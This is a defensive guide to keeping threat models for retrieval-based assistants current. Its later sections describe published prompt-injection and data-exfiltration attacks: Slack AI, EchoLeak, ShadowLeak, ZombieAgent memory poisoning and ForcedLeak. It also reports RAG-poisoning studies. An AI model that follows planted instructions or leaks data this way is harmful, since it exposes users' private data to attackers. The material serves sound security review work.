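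This is a useful check of the program, but a perfect score is unsurprising when every change is already in the files it compares. The kinds of change Dutta and Moharir list do not include a change of writers. If the shop let contractors edit the handbook and nobody revised its trust label, the old and new files would match and the program would report nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations.

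Scanners can automate some of the declarations. Cisco's *AI BOM* searches code, software packages and cloud environments for models, tools, connected servers and datasets, which could fill in much of a tool register. Its list of what it finds doesn't include writers. For now, an operator can automate most of the tool entries and export the lists of accounts, but someone still has to trace the writers by hand and add them to whichever format the operator uses.

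### How a register goes wrong

If a writer field contains "internal", "our data" or the name of a department, someone has usually recorded who owns the store instead of who can write to it. The mistake is harder to see when the field names a group, because the entry stays correct while the group grows. Recording the number of members beside the group's name makes the growth visible at the next check.

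Tools missing from the register tend to show up in the assistant's logs as calls to a function that has no entry. A register can miss a tool if it relies on a scan like the one in *Detecting Shadow AI*, which looks for AI agents on company computers by reading configuration files in each user's profile. Many agents also read configuration files inside a project's folder, and the scan misses any server that appears only there.

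If the assistant quotes a passage that is no longer in the original, or one whose author isn't among the recorded writers, the model is probably reading a copy that isn't in the register. A slow refresh can also explain an outdated passage, so it makes sense to check the refresh interval before searching for another store.

Empty fields can mislead because readers take them to mean "nobody" or "none". CycloneDX lets authors mark parts of an inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown, and a single word in a spreadsheet can do the same. Last-checked dates can also mislead. If every entry gets a new date on the same afternoon and nothing else changes, someone may have updated the column without opening any settings. A reviewer can check by choosing one source and asking its owner to open the live permission page.

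## Deciding which changes need a review, and who does it

The shop last checked its register against the live settings on 2 October 2026. An entry becomes wrong as soon as somebody changes a setting it describes. None of the shop's four changes went through code review, in which one developer reads another's work before it takes effect, so the shop needs another way to notice changes and a rule for deciding which ones need a review.

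### Where to catch changes that involve no code

Most of these changes leave a trace, but often in front of someone who doesn't know that an assistant reads the source.

| Where to look | Change that matters | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector settings | An administrator connects a service or switches on one of its functions | Alerts from the administration log |
| Identity groups | A group that can edit a source gains members | Membership alerts, or a regular count of members |
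| Sharing defaults | New folders open to more people than before | An alert on the default, or an empty test folder |
| Index configuration | The index takes in another folder, comments or attachments | A comparison of indexed locations with the register |
| Supplier notices | A supplier announces a new function or model | A shared address that somebody reads |

Connector settings are usually the easiest to watch, because few people can change them. Group membership is harder to watch. If the contractors' company keeps its group in its own directory, the shop may get no log entry when a tenth member joins, so someone has to count the members and compare the total with the register.

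A sharing default affects documents that don't exist yet. Suppose an administrator changes the handbook's default so that anyone with a link can edit new folders. Existing folders keep their old permissions, so checking them won't reveal the problem. The next folder an employee creates will be open to outsiders, and the nightly index will pick it up. Creating an empty folder and checking who can edit it would reveal the problem sooner.

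The index configuration determines how much of a source reaches the model. If the shop extended its mailbox index to the spam folder, the same strangers could write to the mailbox, so the list of writers would still be correct, but messages that the mail filter had rejected would now enter the model's context.

Suppliers often send change notices to whoever pays the bill, and the notices can arrive after the change. They are useful reminders to check, but the shop still has to compare the live tools with the approved ones.

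Reviewers should get the information for all of these checks from the settings themselves. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, does not accept generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state. By the same standard, a reviewer should read the tool list from the application rather than ask the assistant which tools it has. FedRAMP uses "drift" for changes that take a system away from its intended and assessed state, and its examples include changes to configurations and privileges.

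### Continuous threat modelling

Some teams try to prevent drift by updating the threat model as part of everyday development. The software company Autodesk published a method in which developers consider the security effects of each piece of planned work. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes an automated version. MAESTRO is a framework that sorts threats to AI agents into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider system of agents and services. The paper's program, TITO, scans source code for tools, stored memory and calls to a model, then looks for threats that cross the layers.

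In one example, TITO scanned an assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and 9 threats. One route led from a user's message through the model to all of these tools, with no check along the way. A conventional scanner might flag the command function, but it would not connect that function to text an attacker can write.

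TITO runs whenever a developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. It compares the threats in the proposed version with those in the existing one, reports only the difference, and can block the change if a new threat is serious enough. This is a sensible way to review a tool that a developer adds in code, but none of the shop's four changes would have triggered it, because none produced a pull request. Leath and Huang acknowledge that scanning code covers only the first three layers. Assessing the other four, which include deployment infrastructure and links to outside services, requires information from the running system. They plan to add alerts for changes in an agent's registered tools.

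An operator can narrow this gap by exporting settings to the code repository. Each night, a program could save the tool list, the group members and the indexed folders to a file there. When the contractors' group grew, one line would change, and a person could review it like a code change. Like other exports, the file would still omit writers without accounts.

Leath and Huang write that teams using TITO, their own program, "consistently report a measurable behavioral shift", with developers adding checks earlier. They give no measurements and don't say how many teams they mean. Their post is good evidence that such a scan can run on every code change, but it doesn't establish that scanning keeps threat models more accurate.

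### Three review policies

An operator can review the assistant at fixed intervals, review every change as if it were a new release, or sort changes into tiers and treat each tier differently.

Reviews at fixed intervals are the simplest to organise, and the delay before they catch a change is easy to calculate. If changes are equally likely at any time, a review every N days finds a change after N/2 days on average and after N days at worst. With a review every 90 days, the supplier's sending function would typically have stayed open to attack for about six weeks. Monthly reviews would cut that to about two weeks but take three times the work.

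Unlike alerts, an interval review compares the whole system with the register, so it can find changes that nobody reported and combinations that nobody considered. The reviewer has to open the live settings to do this. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025) records that someone reviewed the document on 19 March 2025 and found that it needed no changes. That entry is about the wording of the standard. If a threat model's history contained only entries like this, a reader could not tell whether anyone had looked at the system.

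Reviewing every change as a new release would give the shortest delay, provided that the operator notices every change. It would also create a lot of work, and FedRAMP's history suggests that people will restructure their systems to avoid it. Cloud providers with federal customers used to need the government's permission before making significant changes to their own services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this one of the largest incentives for providers to build separate versions for government. In the shop, reviewers who did a full review for each new member of a group would mostly approve harmless changes, and after dozens of those they may stop reading closely.

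FedRAMP has since divided changes into tiers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers previously had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change and now must give advance notice only of "transformative" ones. The details are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

| FedRAMP's category | Meaning | Notice |
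|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Recurs regularly as part of normal operations | None |
| Adaptive | Does not recur routinely and brings no substantial new risk | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Brings potential risks that need an in-depth assessment | 30 business days before starting, with final plans 10 business days before, and further notices afterwards |

A change that would affect the certification level needs a new assessment and falls outside this scheme. In an emergency, a provider may make any change first and supply the notices and assessment afterwards.

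Tiers save work only if people sort changes correctly, and the order of the questions affects the result. Under FedRAMP's procedure, reviewers check whether a change is routine before they check whether it is transformative. Suppose a company's staff add people to an editing group every week. They do this as part of their normal duties and without executive approval, which are two of FedRAMP's tests for a routine change. A reviewer could file the addition of the first outside contractors as routine and never reach the question about risk. FedRAMP's opening question, whether the change is likely to have a substantive effect on security, doesn't prevent this, because FedRAMP classes routine changes as significant too.

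### Tiers for the shop

The shop can avoid this problem by first asking what effect a change has. Its tiers are based on the number of data-theft paths, S × T, where S is the number of sources written by outsiders and T is the number of tools that can send data out. The table is an example, with deadlines invented to suit a small company.

| Tier | Test | Example | Reviewer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
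| Hold | Adds a data-theft path, or lets the assistant act without a staff check | The mailbox supplier adds a sending function | Security lead, with a developer who can switch the function off | Before use; if already live, switch off the same day and review within 2 working days |
| Review | Adds no path, but brings in outside text, a less trusted kind of writer, more private data or a different model | The shop indexes the mailbox before it has any outward tool | Security lead and the source's owner | Before use; if already live, within 5 working days |
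| Record | Changes any other field in the register | A seventh employee gains the right to edit the handbook | The source's owner | Update the register within 10 working days |
| No review | Changes no field in the register | An employee corrects a delivery price in the handbook | Nobody | None |

The person sorting a change works down the table and stops at the first test the change meets. If nobody can tell whether it meets a test, the change goes into Hold until somebody can. Similarly, FedRAMP requires providers to treat harm to customers as the most serious kind when they don't know its extent.

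Web fetching adds paths, so it belongs in Hold, like the sending function. The contractors' editing rights could fall into Hold or Review, depending on when the shop grants them. If the shop grants them after adding web fetching, they raise the number of paths from six to eight, so they go into Hold. If the shop had granted them at the start, they would have added no paths and gone into Review. A fixed list that assigned "new editors" to one tier would get one of these cases wrong, so whoever sorts changes needs the current values of S and T from the register.

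A change can belong in Hold even if it adds no new source or function. For example, if an administrator let the assistant send some drafts automatically, the drafting tool would become outward and would pair with every source written by outsiders.

Small changes can also add up. A tenth or eleventh contractor belongs in Record, but a group that grows every week may end up with fifty members whom nobody at the shop has met. The shop therefore supplements its tiers with a full comparison of the register and the live settings every three months. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces a control from the US standards agency NIST that similarly requires an organisation to update its configuration policy both at a chosen frequency and after chosen events.

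### What the official texts require

An operator may also have to satisfy external rules. The relevant texts differ in legal force, and most cover new connectors more clearly than new writers.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, comes closest to covering changes like the shop's. It requires threat modelling to cover the security risks of every new or changed setting, before and after the system goes live. It also requires a risk assessment for each external component and for the permissions the AI system receives on other systems. Connecting the support mailbox would trigger all of these requirements.

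Opening the handbook to contractors is a harder case because the setting is in the handbook software, and the permission lets people write to a source instead of letting the assistant use one. ETSI calls someone in the handbook owner's position a "Data Custodian", who controls data permissions and the integrity of the data an AI system uses. But it assigns the duty to evaluate threats primarily to developers and system operators. The custodian shares the duty to keep an inventory, including the connections between its parts. A company could therefore follow the standard carefully and still have no step at which the person who admits new writers informs the person who maintains the threat model.

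The standard is also less demanding about large updates. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of a model and test its security again. In ETSI's usage, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The standard doesn't define a major update. European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The deadline for national bodies to adopt this one and withdraw conflicting standards was 30 September 2026.

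The guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published in May 2026 is also voluntary. It recommends threat modelling when an organisation plans to deploy an agent, and afterwards logging changes to identities and privileges, auditing them regularly for drift, and restricting the agent to an approved list of tools and versions. It does not specify any event that should trigger a review of the threat model.

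One of its hypothetical cases resembles the shop's. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. An operator who took the guidance seriously would review a new connector, but would find it harder to infer that new writers need a review, because the advice on privileges is mainly about what agents may do.

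NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must apply to their own systems and other organisations may adopt. One of these controls, CM-3, covers change control. STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control* reproduces its text, which requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it with security and privacy in mind, and keep a record. The explanatory text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* includes changes to configuration settings and unauthorised changes, so CM-3 can readily cover a new connector. But the organisation chooses which types of change to control, and if it leaves out editing rights on connected sources, CM-3 would not require a review of the contractors' rights.

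*CM-4 Impact Analyses* requires an organisation to analyse changes to a system for possible security and privacy effects before making them. NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)* lists the control for systems of low, moderate and high impact, while STIGViewer lists CM-3 only for moderate and high. An agency with a low-impact assistant would therefore have to analyse a change even if it had no formal approval process. An operator can't analyse a supplier's new function in advance if it arrives unannounced and works immediately, so the operator has to block new functions until it has approved them.

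FedRAMP's tiers will be mandatory for the providers it certifies. Providers that already hold a certification must follow the new rules from 1 January 2027, but there is a grace period. It lasts until 1 June 2027 for the older type of certification, and until the first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027 for the newer type. FedRAMP links CM-4 to the duty to sort changes.

In FedRAMP's examples, a new AI capability is transformative if it affects federal customers' data differently from existing services, for instance because the provider has integrated another company's service. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose that data to new services. A connector that passes federal data to a new supplier would therefore be transformative and need advance notice. The examples don't cover who can write to a data source.

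The EU AI Act's rule on "substantial modification" is legally binding, but it is about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification leads to a new assessment, and a company that makes one to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. ETSI's standard also notes that system operators can become providers under the Act if they make changes.

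The shop's assistant, which answers questions about returns, is unlikely to be high-risk. For a recruiter's system that scores CVs, new connectors or writers could count if the provider had not planned for them and they weakened the cybersecurity the Act requires, though the definition mentions neither connectors nor writers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

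| Text | Binding? | Does a new connector clearly count? | Do new writers clearly count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Yes | No |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | No | Implied by the approved list of tools | No |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, for US federal agencies' systems | Yes for impact analysis; for change control, if the organisation lists it | No, unless the organisation lists it |
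| FedRAMP's change rules | Yes, for certified providers, from the dates above | Yes, if it changes how the service handles federal data | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose |

An operator who took a list of triggers from any of these texts would probably catch the mailbox connector but might miss the contractors. Under the shop's tiers, a new kind of writer is enough to trigger a review.

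### Dividing the work

Nobody at the shop knows enough to review every change alone. The head of support knows why the contractors need to edit the handbook and how far to trust their company, but may not know about the sending function. The developers know which tools the assistant has. The security lead can assess the contractors' access and the assistant's tools together, but only after somebody reports the change.

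The official texts divide the work in much the same way. CM-4 gives impact analysis to staff with security or privacy responsibilities and the skills to judge a change. Open Security Architecture's explanation adds that they should read the system's design documents, consider effects on supply-chain partners, and assess whether the change needs further controls. CM-3 suggests that a board approve changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3* includes NIST's advice to consider adding people from the development organisation when the board discusses a new system or a major upgrade.

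A review board would be excessive for an organization with four data sources. It can instead assign reviews using the register, which already lists an owner for every source except the web.

| Role | At the shop | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Source owner | Head of support, web-shop manager | Report changes in writers, sharing and indexing; count the members of outside groups |
| Product team | The assistant's developers | Compare live tools with the register; switch off functions in Hold; watch supplier notices |
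| Security staff | Security lead | Decide the tier, review changes in Hold and Review, update the threat model |

The developers are also responsible for web pages, since they manage the fetching tool. Each owner only has to report what changed. A head of support who wants the contractors to start on Monday has a reason to call the change minor, so the security lead should choose the tier and check a few of the Record entries each month. If the security lead asks for a change, somebody else should review it. For transformative changes, FedRAMP recommends an outside assessor where a security decision needs human judgement, and suggests limiting the assessor's work to those decisions.

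A short note on each change lets people check the sorting later. FedRAMP requires providers to record the category and the reason for choosing it, the purpose of the change, its impact analysis and the approver's name and title. They must also keep 12 months of past notifications available. The shop can also record S and T before and after the change, so that anyone who doubts the decision can repeat the calculation. For the sending function, the note would read "S = 2, T = 0 to 1, paths 0 to 2, Hold".

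ETSI, NIST, FedRAMP, and Leath and Huang assign duties, but they don't report how well organisations carry them out or how often operators update their threat models in practice. The shop therefore has to use its own judgement in choosing a quarterly comparison, weighing the work of comparing against the delay in finding changes. It should compare more often if it keeps finding changes that nobody reported.

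The shop also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If the security lead is on holiday when the supplier adds its sending function, a developer can switch the function off that day, and it stays off until the review is done. If a change in Review is already live and the review isn't finished within five working days, the shop goes back to the previous setting, for example by removing the mailbox from the index. The support staff then lose a feature until the review is done, but no attack path stays open.

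## Reviewing a new data source

Under the shop's tiers, the security lead and the head of support must review the support mailbox before the assistant reads it. Reviewers of a new source trace a piece of text from its writer to the model, and then to whatever the model can do with it.

1. Who can write to the source? The answer includes people whose text arrives through forms, attachments and copies.
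2. What does the parser keep? The parser is the program that turns a file or message into plain text for the index.
3. How likely is the search to return a planted passage, and for which questions?
4. Which users' sessions will read it? A passage that reaches a manager's session can draw on everything the manager may open.
5. Which existing tools can it influence? The operator may have approved some of them when only employees could write to the assistant's sources.
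6. How can the operator withdraw the source, or one document in it?

The parser needs a test because it often keeps text that people don't see. An email can contain white letters on a white background, and a document can carry comments, earlier wording or a description in its metadata. An employee who opens the file and finds nothing odd may have missed text that the model will read. Reviewers can reuse the harmless-word test for forms by putting a different word in each of these places and checking which words reach the index.

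### Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. On 14 August 2024 it also began to read uploaded files and connected drives. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack that the company had tested on messages before the change. Someone with an account in the workspace posted an instruction in a public channel that had no other members. Slack AI searches public channels even if the user hasn't joined them. When a user asked for a secret key stored in a private channel, the search returned both the message with the key and the attacker's instruction, and the answer contained a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker.

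The new file feature meant that an attacker no longer needed an account. An outsider could hide an instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor considered this attack "highly likely" to work but did not test it, and demonstrated only the attack through messages. Slack at first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. Slack released a patch on the day PromptArmor published. Slack (2024) described the attacker as someone with an existing account in the same workspace, which fits the message attack but not the predicted file attack. Administrators could stop Slack AI from reading files, and PromptArmor advised them to do so.

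Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, searches an employee's mailbox along with the company's files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them, so an organisation that switched Copilot on gave every outside sender a way to put text into the assistant's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs exploited this. They sent an employee an email, and Copilot retrieved it when the employee later asked about an ordinary work topic. The model then put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which passed the data to the researchers.

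The email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Ravia considers such emails hard to detect because their instructions could just as well be for the human recipient. As far as he knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. If so, a customer who had found this attack path in a review could only have accepted the risk or gone without Copilot until Microsoft fixed it. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised its patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the fix required nothing from customers.

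ChatGPT users can connect their own mailboxes in a few clicks, so the person who adds a data source may be an employee who has never seen the threat model. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Radware's researchers sent a user an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, Deep Research read the planted email and a genuine one from the personnel department, then sent an employee's name and address to the researchers' server. The researchers' early attempts failed, but they report that the final version worked every time in repeated tests. They don't say how many tests they ran.

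The request came from OpenAI's own servers, so the user's employer could not have seen it by monitoring its network. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around OpenAI's defences, which Radware reported in September. This version could start from an email or a shared file. It could also collect addresses from the inbox, so that the attacker's server could send the same email to each of them. OpenAI fixed it in December. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, an aggregator's summary and so a weak source, says OpenAI barred the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions.

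| Attack | Supplier informed | Fixed | Known malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, through messages | 14 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access on 21 August 2024 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | None known |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | None in Radware's account, which describes only its own tests |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | None in Radware's account, which describes only its own tests |

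All four were researchers' demonstrations, but some descriptions make them sound like crimes. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, calls the attack of that name a "real-world" exploit in its title. In security research, an exploit is a working attack, whether or not anybody has used it to do harm. More seriously, the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that data thefts had happened before the fix. The entry is labelled "AI generated", and nothing in Radware's account supports the claim.

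The lack of known thefts is only moderately reassuring. Slack AI's answer did not cite the attacker's message, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the user's screen. Suppliers can search their own logs, as Slack and Microsoft presumably did, but a customer would have had little chance of noticing either attack.

The fifth question in the review has to cover more than the register's list of tools, because in the Slack AI and Copilot cases the data left through the window that displayed the answers. A window that loads images from the web, or shows links a user can click, can carry data to an outsider without any tool call. When counting data-theft paths, the operator should treat such a window as an outward tool.

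### Getting a planted passage retrieved

A planted text has no effect until the search returns it, so an attack has to succeed twice:

chance of success = chance that the search returns the text × chance that the model then follows it

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that even a store of millions of documents offers little protection against a few planted texts. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, picked a false answer to each question, and planted five short texts per question. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the search would return the text, and the other part supported the false answer. They assumed that the attacker could not read the store or query the model.

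| Collection | Genuine texts | Questions answered with the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

These figures are for PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, with an attacker who had no access to the search program. On Natural Questions, the search always returned planted texts that only repeated the question, but these produced the false answer in only 3% of cases. Texts with only the false information produced it in 69% of cases. That rate was not higher partly because the search returned fewer of these texts.

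The size of the store mattered little because the search returned only the five closest passages. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of those five were planted, so the model rarely saw a genuine passage that could contradict them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, fewer than *PoisonedRAG* used, and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

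Both attacks relied on conditions that many working systems don't meet. Such systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, and users don't phrase a question exactly as an attacker expects. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks in this more realistic setting and found that slightly rewording the question could halve their success. A chunk boundary could also split a planted text, separating the part that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model.

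Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added a reranker, a program that analyzes the first search results in more detail and reorders them. Across six models, chunking and reranking together cut *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate from 84–93% to 12–17%. With chunks of 128 characters, the best surviving piece of a planted document typically kept about a third of the document's similarity to the question.

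An ordinary search pipeline may not be enough defence, because both teams then built attacks that allowed for it. Nie and colleagues wrote texts in which each piece makes sense alone, and the attack's success rate returned to 89–96%. Four published defences reduced it to between 65% and 86%. The exact numbers need some caution, since they report in a note at least 91.5% success across a range of settings, but their table shows a value of 71.6% within that range. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write the planted texts, without access to the target system, and its texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at getting false facts into answers. They warn that testing with the older attacks may give an operator a false sense of security.

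Those studies planted false information. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions. The researchers added text to product pages telling a shopping assistant to recommend the product, then indexed the pages again and ran the whole pipeline. About a fifth of the edited pages that had ranked tenth before the attack no longer reached the reranker, because the added text made them less relevant to the shopper's query. Blunt commands to the model reached the reranker in 59% of cases, compared with 87% or more for instructions that another language model had written and refined. Attacks made of optimised strings of tokens succeeded across the whole pipeline less than 2% of the time.

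Reranking helped the attackers on average in this study, but it stopped most of the older attacks in Nie and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that Yin and colleagues' reranker was a language model that could follow the planted instructions, while Nie and colleagues used smaller programs that only score relevance. An operator who switches to a language model for reranking may therefore expose the system to injection at another step. Yin and colleagues chose a model they knew to be highly vulnerable, so their attack success rates probably overstate the danger to stronger models.

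An attack's success also depends on the search settings and the model. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack got its texts retrieved together 38% of the time when the search compared meaning alone, and never when it also matched keywords. Keyword matching is easy to add, but Hu and colleagues design their texts to score well on both meaning and keywords. *Semantic Chameleon* also found that planted texts succeeded in 46.7% of scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93.3% with Llama 4. The paper tested each model on only 15 scenarios (7 and 14 successes), which is too few to rank the models precisely.

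The operator should usually assume that a determined writer can write a passage that the system will retrieve for some predictable question. The senders in EchoLeak didn't need to know the employee's exact words, because they wrote one long email covering many common office topics. Testing the operator's pipeline is still worthwhile, since it shows which questions retrieve passages from the new source and how many of those passages reach the model at once.

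### Choices at ingestion

Ingestion is the step where the application takes text from a source and adds it to the index. The operator has five main options at this step and can combine them.

| Choice | What the operator does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Leaves out the source, or the riskiest part of it | Users may paste the text in themselves |
| Quarantine | Holds new text until a scanner or a person clears it | Well-disguised instructions pass, and users wait longer |
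| Index separately | Searches outside text only for tasks that need it | Those tasks still mix outside text with private data |
| Label | Stores each passage's origin and possible writers with it | The label has no effect until a control acts on it |
| Restrict by user | Returns only passages that the user may open | Users may open text from strangers, including their own email |

A company can reject only part of a new data source. Slack's setting, for example, let companies keep searching messages but exclude files, the part of the feature that brought in documents from outside.

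Quarantine depends on how well planted instructions can be recognised. Yin and colleagues trained a small detector on a sample of attacks, and it scored 97.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. None of the ready-made defences they tried worked against every attack, and an attacker who knows about the detector can look for wording it misses, as the EchoLeak team did with Microsoft's filter. Radware recommends removing invisible text and suspicious formatting from emails before the agent reads them. This keeps the agent from reading text that a person wouldn't see, but it doesn't remove visible instructions, and Radware expects it to be much less effective against attacks like ShadowLeak than against hidden text in general.

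A separate index addresses what Ravia calls a "scope violation", in which text from an outsider makes the model use private data that the outsider can't open. If the assistant searches incoming mail only when the user asks about mail, a planted email can't affect the answer to a question about salaries. The separation fails if the application later puts results from both indexes into one context.

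Each chunk's label must accurately identify who wrote the text. An employee's reply may quote a stranger's email below the signature, and a label that names only the employee would make the stranger's words look trustworthy. Where the parser can't separate the two, the label should name the less trusted writer. Controls can later use these labels to determine what the assistant may do after reading a passage, but adding labels to a source that is already indexed usually means indexing it again.

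Restricting results by user protects document confidentiality. In Slack, limiting the search to channels the user had joined would have helped. Restricting results by user would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read both the attacker's email and the private data.

### Withdrawing a source or a document

Deleting a document may leave planted text in use, because the assistant often reads a copy. The index can keep the text permanently if a refresh adds new documents without removing deleted ones. A cache may store recent search results or answers and reuse them. The application may also have summarised a long email thread that contained the text. Planted text is harder to find in a summary, because the model may have reworded it and a search for the original words would then miss it.

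Saved memories last longest, because ChatGPT can store facts about a user and consult them in later conversations. In one ZombieAgent test, a user shared a file once, and ChatGPT saved a rule from it. The rule made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering each later message from the user. OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from using memory and connectors in the same chat, but Radware found a sequence that the restriction didn't cover.

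Deleting the file would have left the saved rule in place. Deleting the attacker's email would have interrupted the leak, but the attacker could have sent a new email. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without sending any data out. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how comments on web pages can also alter these memories when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise the pages. An operator who disconnects a mailbox therefore also has to inspect what the assistant saved while the mailbox was connected.

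The application can give each document an identifier at ingestion and store that identifier with every chunk, summary and memory derived from the document. It can also log which sessions received text from the document. If somebody finds a planted passage, the operator first stops the assistant from reading the source and keeps a copy for the investigation. The operator then uses the identifier to delete everything derived from the document and the log to find the answers it may have affected, but deletion cannot recall answers that employees have already passed on to customers.

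### The shop's mailbox

When the shop reviews the mailbox, the assistant has one outsider-written source, the order database with its delivery notes. It has no outward tool.

The shop publishes the support address on its website, so anyone can write to the mailbox. To test the parser, the developers send it an email with a different nonsense word in each of four places: the visible text, white text, a quoted message and a comment inside an attached document. All four words appear in the index. The developers then set the parser to drop invisible text and skip attachments, since support staff can open an attachment when they need it.

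Customers ask about returns, refunds and deliveries every day, and a stranger can send as many emails on those subjects as the mail filter lets through, so the reviewers assume that a planted email will reach the model. They consider limiting retrieval to emails from the address on the customer's order, but customers often write from a second address. The developers instead put the mailbox in its own index, which the assistant searches only when an employee asks about earlier correspondence. A question about the refund rules then retrieves text only from the handbook.

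Every support employee's session can read both the mailbox and any customer's order, but the drafting tool is the only tool a planted email can influence, and staff review its output. The developers also check the assistant's window and the draft editor. Both show plain text without images or clickable links, so neither counts as an outward tool.

To test withdrawal, the developers delete the email with the nonsense words. Its chunks disappear at the next refresh, within 15 minutes, but the visible word still turns up in a search because a colleague's reply quotes the email. The developers set the parser to drop quoted messages as well, which removes little information because the originals are usually in the mailbox. The assistant has no saved memory to clear.

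The security lead approves the connection and writes "S = 1 to 2, T = 0, paths 0, Review" in the change note, along with the conditions the approval depends on: staff check every draft, the assistant searches the mailbox only for correspondence, and both windows show plain text. If a developer later lets the assistant's window load images, T rises to 1, and the mailbox and the delivery notes each gain a path to customer data. The change would therefore go into Hold.

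## Reviewing a change in who can write to a source

Letting contractors edit the handbook gives reviewers much less to examine than connecting the shop's mailbox did, because the mailbox was a new source. The assistant still reads a source called "handbook" through the same index and in the same format, and at first the pages themselves are unchanged. The only difference is a permission in the handbook software, which the assistant's developers have no reason to check.

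The group of people who can write to a source can grow in many ordinary ways. A team makes a private code repository public, and although only its members can change the files, strangers can usually open issues and comment. An employee posts the link to an internal form on a public page. An administrator enables guest accounts, and a folder that "everyone" may edit is now open to people from other companies. A company forgets to renew a domain, and a stranger registers it. Nobody has to open the assistant's settings for any of these, so growth in who can write is the hardest kind of change to notice.

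Published accounts of attacks rarely begin with a change in who can write to a source. Three well-documented attacks from 2025 and 2026 each started in a source that outsiders could already write to before a model began reading it.

### ForcedLeak: a public form and an expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce platform runs AI agents that work on customer records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public web page and saves each visitor's answers as a lead, meaning a possible customer. Researchers at the security company Noma found that a visitor could use the form to plant instructions for the agent (*ForcedLeak*, reposted by Nytro, 2025).

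The researchers first looked for a field with enough room. The name, company and email fields allowed only 40 to 80 characters, which they judged too short, but the description field allowed 42,000. They submitted a lead and then, acting as an employee, asked the agent to answer that lead's questions. The agent read the description, collected other leads' email addresses and sent them to the researchers' server in an image's URL, as in EchoLeak.

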